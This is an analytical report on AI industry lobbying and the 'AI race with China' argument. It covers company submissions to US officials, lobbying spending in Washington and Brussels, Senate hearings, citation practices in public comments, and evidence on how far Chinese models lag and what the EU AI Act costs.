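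Google also warned that foreign entities could use wrongly granted patents to block American innovation, noting that the number of US patents granted to China had grown by more than 30 percent in a year. It therefore wanted to preserve a procedure for challenging weak patents. The reference to China gives this request a strategic purpose, but Google would have had good reason to make it anyway, because the procedure would be just as useful to it against American patent holders.

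Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. Chip controls handicap its Chinese competitors, and other companies lose the sales. Compulsory testing would probably cost Anthropic less than it would cost a competitor with no testing programme. But the company has also given up some business. Chhabra (2025) told senators on Anthropic's behalf that it had stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and that no other frontier developer had done so. This suggests that Anthropic's concern about China is at least partly sincere, though it is not evidence that chip controls work.

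Business models also don't explain every difference. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to closed models and need huge numbers of chips. Yet Anthropic wanted to make it harder for second-tier countries to buy chips, while OpenAI wanted to move most of those countries into the top tier. The companies' leaders may have disagreed about the danger or about what the administration would accept.

This kind of analysis risks finding a commercial motive for everything. If Anthropic had opposed chip controls, a critic could have said that it wanted more data centres abroad to run its models. A better test would be to predict each company's requests from its business model before reading its submission, then count how many predictions were wrong. Without such a test, the table shows only that the requests are compatible with self-interest.

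A request made purely out of self-interest can still rest on a true claim. Google probably knows better than any official how much an export rule would cost its cloud business, although it also has a reason to exaggerate. Hollywood's signatories would earn money from the licences they recommended, but that does not make licensing unworkable. A respondent's interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, and support from people with less at stake, such as Sag, makes a claim somewhat more credible. But whether state laws slow developers, or whether copyright decides the AI race, depends on facts about the laws and the models.

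### The change of speakers in 2026

In 2025 companies warned officials that regulation could make America lose its lead, and by September 2026 officials were repeating that warning to the heads of some of those companies.

By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had moved well beyond the company's request for testing capacity. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote about how far policy lags behind the technology. Alongside the essay, Anthropic called for binding audits of frontier models, The Decoder reported. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics accused the signatories of seeking regulatory capture and of being naive about China.

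On September 12, Amodei published another essay, urging companies and governments to slow the rate at which AI capabilities improve. He warned that humans could lose control of AI systems and called for international cooperation. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they shared his concerns. Altman also said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 for safety reasons.

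*Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports the replies, which came the next day. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI, wins." He accepted that the government could add guardrails, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China." He wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. OpenAI had recommended a similar voluntary approach in 2025, but Johnson was now defending it against industry leaders who wanted governments to do more.

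Trump also called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, according to Hsiao (2026). Chinese state media called the same push an American strategy to contain China.

Accusations of self-interest also changed direction. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "stop pretending" that their motives were purely altruistic, saying their companies could face enormous legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He added that they needed nobody's permission to slow down. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a reason to want a rule that covers everyone. Johnson applied the same reasoning to countries when arguing against such a rule in America alone.

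Only part of the industry changed sides. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg released new open models with an essay that presented Meta's commitment to openness as critical to challenging the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Nolan (2026) read the essay's criticism of concentrated control over AI as aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic.

A call to slow down can also be consistent with the competitiveness argument, because a country with a larger lead can spend more time on safety before its rival catches up. Anthropic makes the competitiveness argument in a paper setting out two scenarios for 2028, saying that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Altman's position is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's 2025 submission, in which Lehane described a narrow, shrinking lead and treated delay caused by state laws as a threat to national security.

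## What do lobbying records and testimony add?

Besides writing to governments, companies and other groups hire lobbyists, meet officials and testify before legislatures. Lobbying records show roughly how much lobbying takes place, but seldom what anyone argued. Hearing transcripts contain the arguments and the politicians' responses to them.

### Lobbying in Washington

The number of US federal lobbyists working on AI was flat until 2022 and then grew quickly, according to *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady's (2026) count for the consumer group Public Citizen.

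| Year | Lobbyists reporting AI work | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

Growth has slowed, from 66 percent in 2023 to 15 percent in 2025. Over the same three years, the number of clients rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Many lobbyists work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the 6,110 pairings.

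These figures come from a search of disclosures filed with the House of Representatives for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. One mention in a year is enough to count someone as an AI lobbyist, even if that person worked mostly on other issues, such as taxes. The search also misses some relevant work, such as lobbying about data centres that a filing describes only as "energy infrastructure". The count therefore shows how common AI lobbying is among lobbyists, but not how much effort they put into it.

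Spending has risen too. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbying firms' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent on a year earlier. That increase implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, more than the record reported for the fourth quarter. The two analyses must have used different methods or different versions of the data, so their figures do not form a single trend.

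Neither total measures spending on AI alone. Lobbying firms do not have to divide their income by subject, so if a client pays $50,000 for work on AI, taxes and trade, Bloomberg Government counts the whole sum. Its search terms also include "robotics" and "internet of things". However, its analysis leaves out what companies report for their own lobbying staff.

Microsoft paid outside firms more than $772,000 in the first quarter of 2026 for lobbying that included AI, and spent nearly $2.4 million on lobbying of all kinds. Its spending on AI lobbying could be below $772,000, because the firms also worked on other subjects, or above it, because Microsoft's own employees lobby too. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech company, but this is also a total for all subjects.

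The problem is smaller for companies that do little besides AI. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly twice as much, according to Financial Times figures summarised in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. But the two companies' filings also covered cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, according to Quartz (2026). An AI company lobbying to sell software to the Pentagon may have no reason to mention China.

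### Why money does not measure an argument

Adding up companies' spending can also combine money spent on opposite sides of an issue. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 61 percent on a year earlier. Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about chip export controls, so the total may include money spent for and against the same policy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for secure AI, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", though the same article notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

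Critics of AI companies also hire lobbyists. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, which Bloomberg Government compared to Nvidia's spending. These payments are part of the $130 million. The association's chairman, Mitch Glazier, said he had been telling the White House and Congress that weaker copyright protection would mean "giving away American IP to the rest of the world." This is a competitiveness argument against the AI companies' position on copyright.

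Some clients hire AI lobbyists mainly to help them sell to government. More than 100 clients hired AI lobbyists for the first time in early 2026, and Oprysko found that many were not trying to advance particular legislation. Coretsu, a startup that makes AI tools for government, paid five firms $610,000 in a single quarter. Growth in AI lobbying therefore partly reflects a growing market for government contracts.

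The written descriptions in the filings add little. One firm described its work for Nvidia as concerning issues "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). The description doesn't show whether Nvidia wanted more exports or fewer. The same article describes a White House meeting on December 10, 2025, where lobbyists and executives pressed for "strategies to ensure US dominance", including more exports of AI chips and tools. That argument is known because the meeting was televised and Bruce Mehlman, a lobbyist who attended, talked to reporters.

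The reports that lobbyists file are fairly reliable. For GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), congressional auditors examined a random sample of 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94 percent of all such reports. But the law does not require the auditors to check whether the reports cover all lobbying. It also does not count someone as a client's lobbyist if lobbying takes up less than 20 percent of the time they spend working for that client over three months, which would usually exclude a chief executive who visits a few senators.

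Lobbying records do not cover other kinds of influence. TurbineOne, a defence company, uses the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for advice on its messaging about AI. Forbes Tate has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so it does not disclose the fees. Political donations appear in separate records. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a group that supports President Trump, about eleven times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

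### Lobbying in Brussels and London

The best-known figures for Brussels come from two watchdog groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which add up the yearly lobbying costs that companies and associations declare in the EU Transparency Register. By their count, the digital industry's spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025 (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, 2025). They also estimated that the industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023.

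A later report by the same groups put large technology companies' spending at €73 million. It included only organisations that declared at least €1 million a year, so the lower figure does not mean that spending halved. *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026) assigns the money to 2026, while *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (The Brussels Times, 2026) assigns the report's overall total to 2025. The report came out in June, so it cannot cover the whole of 2026.

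All these sums depend on what companies choose to declare. Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament, points out that the law does not require registration and that there are no effective sanctions for bad data. The watchdogs consider their latest total an underestimate.

Meeting records are more informative about AI. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the Parliament in the first half of 2025, about three per working day in total. AI was the topic they lobbied on most, according to the watchdogs' summary in MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

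The Financial Times has since made a longer count, running from the 2024 European election to the autumn of 2026. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reports that the newspaper found 302 meetings for Google, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon, each more than any single European company had. These totals cover every subject, including the companies' disputes with the Commission over app stores and online marketplaces, but they do suggest that the companies with the most access in Brussels are foreign. When Google tells a European official that a rule will hurt Europe's competitiveness, the argument therefore comes from one of the rivals that Europe wants to catch up with.

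British records contain no spending figures, so the closest equivalent would be a count of ministers' meetings with AI companies. The total would depend heavily on definitions. Microsoft develops AI, but a minister might meet its staff about a contract for office software. A round table with ten companies could count as one meeting or as ten. The count would also omit companies' contacts with most civil servants, who do much of the detailed policy work.

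### The Senate's oversight hearings

Testimony fills some of these gaps, because witnesses have to give reasons in public and senators can question them. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Three dealt with general rules and legislation, and the others with journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. In all, 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony.

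Leach grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, looking for beliefs about AI that witnesses and senators shared. The three that stood out were that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third belief AI nationalism.

William Dally of Nvidia said Congress should weigh concerns about security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead" in AI. Rijul Gupta, head of the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, warned against adopting China's state-driven approach to regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven tradition. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and asked how America could promote AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

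Leach finds it contradictory that industry witnesses described AI as both unstoppable and fragile enough for regulation to stall. The competitiveness argument could reconcile the two claims. If someone will build the technology whatever Congress does, a strict law cannot prevent it but might let another country overtake the United States and build it first.

The paper is good evidence that both companies and senators used the argument, but weaker evidence that senators learned it from companies. In Leach's account, senators took up AI nationalism after industry representatives presented it. But Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally or Gupta had testified, and American politicians had been worrying about Chinese AI since 2017. Leach also chose representative quotations instead of counting how many speakers used each theme, so the study cannot show how common the argument was.

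Companies also did not dominate the witness list as clearly as Leach suggests. In the text, Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the appendix lists all 21 witnesses. Leach classifies eight of them only as technology industry and notes that another five had present or past ties to it. The other eight were four academics, three representatives of the media industry and New Hampshire's secretary of state.

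### "Winning the AI Race"

The Senate Commerce Committee invited a narrower group to its May 8, 2025 hearing, "Winning the AI Race", held after Republicans had taken control of the chamber. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the witnesses as coming from infrastructure, hardware and software companies. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Altman and Smith had also testified at the earlier hearings, but this one included no academics or critics of the industry.

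Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, used the race to argue for lighter regulation. He promised a bill that would let companies test AI products under relaxed rules, and asked what would happen if America copied Europe and required approval before release. Altman said that would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, at the first of the Judiciary subcommittee's hearings, Altman had proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. A licence is a form of prior approval, so what he told senators had changed considerably, though he had always wanted to spare smaller developers.

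The other witnesses connected the race to their own companies' markets. Smith said the most important factor would be whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Su accepted that export controls had a role in national security, but warned that countries unable to buy American chips would turn to other suppliers. Both arguments favour selling more abroad, and Microsoft and AMD both have foreign sales.

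Democrats did not challenge the goal of leadership in AI either. Tammy Duckworth shared it with Cruz but disagreed about what endangered it, arguing that the Trump administration's cuts to publicly funded research would weaken America's technological position. The hearing's title had already made that goal the starting point, much as the White House's request for information did for written comments.

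Later committees have kept the language but sometimes invited a wider range of witnesses. In June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing with "American Dominance" in its title. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, testified there about the risks the AI industry poses to the economy and the public, according to the institute (2026). At another hearing that year, a representative of the trade group ITI spoke of protecting the "U.S. tech stack", and a former State Department official described AI dominance as a national security imperative, Legis1 (2026) reports.

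### Setting the agenda

Choosing a hearing's title and witnesses is an example of agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry might capture American regulation. Agenda-setting was the channel of influence they named most often, with fifteen mentioning it. Thirteen named advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, nine the management of information, seven the industry's social status, and seven its influence over the media.

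These numbers show what experts worry about, not how strong each channel is, since a form of influence that fifteen people notice can be weaker than one that nine notice. The answers still help interpret the lobbying data. If a company persuades officials to think of AI policy as a race, it may later need fewer meetings to defeat a particular rule, and its spending could fall as its influence grows. Alternatively, officials may have adopted the idea for their own reasons, and companies may repeat it because they know officials will welcome it.

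### Public and private positions

What companies tell officials in private might also differ from what they say in public. In June 2023 Time magazine published documents about OpenAI that it had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. One was a paper OpenAI had given EU officials in September 2022, while the EU was drafting its AI Act. The draft placed its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes, and it did not want general-purpose models automatically classed as high-risk. By the time the documents came out, Altman had publicly called for AI regulation, including the licensing agency he proposed to the Senate.

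OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely. It also said that the draft law had changed substantially since then and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

The two positions do not strictly conflict. Altman testified to the Senate eight months after the paper, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in between. He also wanted licences only for models above a certain level of capability, and GPT-3 might have fallen below it. Still, someone who heard only his public statements would not have known that OpenAI had asked for narrower rules in Europe.

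The documents do not suggest that OpenAI saved its competitiveness arguments for private conversations. OpenAI described the paper as being about safe deployment. Altman made a more forceful economic point publicly in May 2023, when he warned reporters that OpenAI might leave the EU. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave.

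## What evidence do the submissions cite?

An official reading a written submission usually has only the text and its sources, whereas a senator can ask a witness how a new law would help China. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

Tran and colleagues counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on AI and found that businesses cited fewer than other organisations in comments of the same length. The count covers every subject the comments raised, so it does not show what evidence supports the competitiveness argument. But in their submissions on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each made a central competitiveness claim without citing a source to support it.

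### How the study counted sources

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's journal of rules and notices, for AI terms and chose 40 dockets from 208 results. The dockets came from ten agencies and contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed duplicates, files without usable text, and 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80 percent of which came from individuals. The remaining 2,664 comments appear to come from only 26 of the 40 dockets, since the main statistical results list 26.

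A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted hyperlinks, footnotes and reference list entries, together with the sentences that cited them. In a test, it found 81 to 90 percent of the items that human annotators had marked, depending on the type of item, and at least 80 percent of what it extracted was correct. The researchers sorted the resulting 26,540 citations into four kinds, mostly by web address or legal format.

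| Kind of source | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 14,403 | 54% |
| Research articles | 5,364 | 20% |
| Government resources | 5,095 | 19% |
| Law | 1,678 | 6% |

"Websites" is a broad category that includes news articles, blog posts and some technical reports. Anthropic, for example, cited a report on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published on the company's own site. The report contains test results but would probably count as a website. The study may therefore miss some of companies' technical evidence.

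### Who cites what

Longer comments have room for more sources, so comparing totals might only show who writes the most. Tran and colleagues used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how many sources each type of commenter would cite in a comment of the same length. They also adjusted for organisations that comment repeatedly and for dockets that attract unusually many citations.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | Estimated citations in a comment of average length |
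|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 times | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | 6.7 |
| Business | – | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 2.5 |

The differences among the top four groups are too small to be statistically reliable, but all four cited more than businesses.

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, though the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 4.6 to 14.6 times. Their citation rates for websites, government resources and legal sources did not differ reliably from those of businesses. Civil society organisations cited all four kinds of source at least twice as often as businesses did. Businesses cited mostly websites, with a model estimate of about 32 government resources, 17 research articles and 6 legal sources for every 100 websites.

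Trade associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate businesses did and government resources at 2.3 times, but research at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies argue informally and leave it to their associations to supply the law and official documents. This would make sense in a rulemaking, where a court may later read the record. But the study compares companies and associations as groups, without matching each company to the associations it belongs to. Associations may simply have more lawyers writing their comments.

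Companies sometimes respond both individually and through a coalition. AI Progress (2025), whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, sent its own response to the AI Action Plan request, emphasising the role of existing copyright law in securing American competitiveness. Any sources in that response would not count towards OpenAI's total, so counting only a company's own submission can understate the evidence offered on its behalf.

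Associations may also cite sources that are not independent. The footnotes in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter include two of the Chamber's own reports, an article from J.P. Morgan's private bank and a speech by Vice President Vance.

### Preprints and self-citation

Preprints, which are papers released before peer review, made up 41.9 percent of research citations. After adjusting for comment length and repeated comments by the same organisation, Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of commenter in their use of preprints. AI researchers routinely publish this way, so citing a preprint is not in itself a sign of weak evidence. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, and recent ones have had little time to do so.

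Self-citation was also common. Tran and colleagues counted a source as a self-citation if the commenter's own organisation had produced it, and 55.8 percent of 779 commenters had at least one. 38 commenters produced 54.8 percent of all the self-citations, or about 55 each. They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. The researchers had expected businesses to cite themselves more than others did, because an earlier study of public health consultations found that pattern for industry. They found no reliable difference between types of commenter. However, their method detects self-citations to research more completely than those to websites, so it could have missed some self-citation by businesses.

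When businesses cited their own research, 64.1 percent of the citations (75 of 117) were to preprints, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. Officials reading these preprints can't rely on an independent author or on peer review. But the number of business citations is small, and the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. They also write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but their results contradict this, since about 40 percent of universities' research citations were to their own work, compared with 16 percent for businesses.

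### Are companies overwhelming officials or asking for trust?

Tran and colleagues asked whether public comments contribute to information capture. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) uses this term for gaining control of a regulation by supplying excessive information. An agency must consider all the comments on a proposed rule, and the law does not limit how much material a group may send. Well-funded groups therefore have reason to add more studies, letters and meetings. Other groups drop out when they run out of time, money or expertise, and the agency then hears mostly from the well-funded ones. This can happen even if nobody intends it and officials try to resist it.

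AI companies cited less technical material in their comments than others did, though one might expect them to cite the most if they were using comments for information capture. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone serve this purpose.

This is only a partial test of Wagner's theory, because comparing comments of equal length removes differences in volume, which were Wagner's concern. Businesses submitted 709 comments, more than any other group in the study, so they could still have supplied a great deal of material in total. Information capture can also happen through meetings and telephone calls, which the study does not cover. An unsourced technical claim may also take an official longer to check than a sourced one, because the official has to find the evidence.

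Information capture should be harder in a consultation like the AI Action Plan request, because responses were limited to 15 pages and officials could ignore material they had no time to read.

The results also support the less flattering view that companies rely on assertion and their standing as experts. Tran and colleagues describe businesses as "issue advocates", who promote a particular policy, and civil society organisations as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options. They add that the industry's sparse citations conflict with its own calls for evidence-based policy.

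The data do not fully support the study's labels. The study does not record which policies a comment supports, and a campaign group could cite fifty sources in favour of a single demand. A company also does not need to cite a source for what a rule would cost it, though it does need to give the figure.

Both views could be right. Companies might see no need to cite many studies because they expect officials to take their word. Tran and colleagues' citation counts cannot settle this, because the study did not check whether the sources supported the claims or measure their effect on regulators. It also did not separate competitiveness claims from other claims; doing so requires reading individual submissions.

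### The sources behind three competitiveness claims

The table gives a central competitiveness claim from each of the March 2025 submissions by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, followed by another claim for comparison.

| Company | Claim | Source in the submission | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The AI race is "effectively over" if only Chinese developers can freely use copyrighted data | None | Absent |
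| OpenAI | A patchwork of state laws risks slowing innovation | News report counting 781 bills | Independent, but only for the number of bills |
| Google | Export rules may hurt competitiveness by burdening American cloud providers | The Diffusion Rule itself | Absent for the burden |
| Google | US patents granted to China grew by over 30 percent in a year | Patent data company | Independent |
| Anthropic | Chip controls have "effectively constrained" rival states | None | Absent |
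| Anthropic | DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons | Anthropic's tests | Self-produced |

OpenAI's copyright claim assumes that Chinese developers have free access to copyrighted data, that American companies would lose theirs, and that the difference is large enough to decide the AI race with China. Lehane wrote that there was "little doubt" about the first assumption but gave no source for any of the three. The submission does cite surveys of parents, including one on whether children need to learn to use AI.

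As evidence on state laws, Lehane linked to a news report that took its count of bills from a consulting firm's online tracker. The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden on companies, because many bills never pass or have little to do with AI developers. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counted 210 bills that year that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Only 20 had passed their legislatures or become law. Lehane could not have known these figures in March, but he could have named laws already in force and estimated what they cost.

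Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) cites only the text of the rule to support its claim that the rule would disproportionately burden American cloud providers. The text shows what the rule required, but not that it would have this effect. Google promised a detailed analysis in a separate consultation on the rule. It gave no source for its claim that differing state laws would slow AI development.

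Google supported its request about patents much better. Besides the figures on Chinese patents, it cited a 2013 law journal article for an error rate of nearly 40 percent in software-related patents. These sources support the claims that mistakes are common and that foreign holders are gaining patents. As Google describes them, they do not show that foreign holders have used patents granted by mistake to block American AI work.

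Anthropic's claim about chip controls is causal, so supporting it would require evidence that Chinese developers would have made more progress without the controls. The submission provides none, and five of its seven footnotes refer to work by Anthropic or its chief executive. The company did cite outside press reports when it warned that a shortage of electricity could drive developers abroad, but it used them to show that some authoritarian governments were offering AI companies cheap energy, not that American companies would accept it.

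A claim without a source may still be true, and the company may have evidence for it. Nearly eight weeks later, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary of its submission on the Diffusion Rule, gave reasons for thinking that chip controls work. The company said Chinese developers such as DeepSeek openly called chip restrictions their main constraint and needed two to four times more power to match American results. DeepSeek's statements come from outside Anthropic, but DeepSeek wants more chips and so has its own reason to complain about the controls.

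Precise figures can lack sources too. In a submission to the White House that October, OpenAI (2025) wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than half of global growth, while the US had contributed "just 51 GW, or 12%." It named no source. The wording suggests that 12 percent is the American share of global growth, but 51 is 12 percent of China's 429. A citation would have let officials check which comparison OpenAI meant. The submission also cites an internal analysis, which estimates that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5 percent to GDP growth over three years.

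The AI Action Plan request may explain part of the problem, because the notice in the Federal Register (2025) asked the public for "priority actions", which encourages respondents to list proposals. The 15-page limit is a weaker explanation, at least for Anthropic and Google, whose submissions were ten and twelve pages long.

Some respondents other than companies also leave competitiveness claims unsourced. AI 2030 (2025), an international network that promotes responsible AI, cited research papers on training data and on the unintended effects of fine-tuning a model. But it gave no source for its claims that European regulators had kept some American AI applications off the market and that such conflicts between rules undermine American leadership. Counting the submission's citations would therefore overstate the support for these claims.

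## Do the main competitiveness claims hold up?

Companies gave no sources for several of their central claims, but outside researchers have measured some of the same things. The researchers' evidence is strongest on how far Chinese models trail American ones. It is weaker on what regulation costs, because many of the published cost figures are forecasts that depend heavily on one or two assumptions.

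### Are rivals close behind?

Release dates provide the best case for this claim. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the scores of major open-weight models on a common index and finds when a publicly available closed model first matched each one. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. When Kimi's weights came out on November 4, the lag was 64 days, about half the 130 days for DeepSeek's R1, which many respondents cited in 2025.

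This kind of lag grows by a day for every day without a new Chinese release and drops when one arrives, so its size depends on the date chosen. It also doesn't predict when China will catch up. By December 3 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had already reached 368.

Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. For open-weight models from any country, it put the average gap at four months since January 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found a gap of about eight months.

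In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking ability between leading open-weight models and the frontier was four to seven months, down from six to 10 months through most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a gap of six to seven months in October, though they warned that some scores came from only a few tests.

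| Source | Model or group | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, average since 2023 | General | 7 months |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
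| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The shorter estimates may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Models may do better on public benchmarks partly because their developers have trained them on similar questions.

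A general score can also hide a large weakness. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure at launch. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that when the British and American institutes tested its hacking ability in July 2026, it scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models. One of the tests gives a model a software vulnerability and measures whether it can build a complete attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Epoch AI's staff also gave six models 11 tasks from their own work. None reliably met their standards, but the open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks such as coding, which the best closed models handled well.

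All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. They also largely omit price and how many people use a model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers, short of chips and guided by Beijing's priorities, are also competing on other kinds of progress. China is ahead in downloadable models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in December and about three months behind Kimi. That supports Meta's warning that developers abroad might build on Chinese models.

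China is therefore between three and eight months behind in the measured ability of released models. These figures do not show that it is as close in everything else a country needs to use AI on a large scale.

### Does regulation slow domestic firms?

The longest-running dispute about costs concerns the EU AI Act. In a 2021 study supporting the Commission's proposal, Andrea Renda and colleagues used the example of an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They estimated that meeting five requirements for high-risk systems would cost €29,277 a year, or about 17 percent of the development cost. The requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness.

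The same year, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation used that study to reach a much higher total. His *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. Moritz Laurer, Renda and Timothy Yeung replied that he had applied the 17 percent to all AI spending, although the requirements covered only high-risk systems. They added that the 17 percent figure was for a company that was not already doing any of the required work.

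The table recalculates Mueller's total to show how much these two assumptions matter. It uses a high-risk share of 10 percent because the Commission expected between 5 and 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. The Commission also estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a €170,000 system, or about 4 percent of that amount.

| Assumption | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
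| 17% on all AI investment | €31 billion |
| 17% on the 10% that is high-risk | €3.1 billion |
| 4% on the 10% that is high-risk | €0.7 billion |

The estimated compliance cost varies by a factor of ten depending on the share of AI that counts as high-risk, and by another factor of about four depending on how much of the required work companies already do. Mueller's total is too high as an estimate of direct compliance costs because the requirements would never have applied to most AI systems. However, a cautious company might comply even when it didn't have to, and none of the three figures includes products that companies abandon because of the law.

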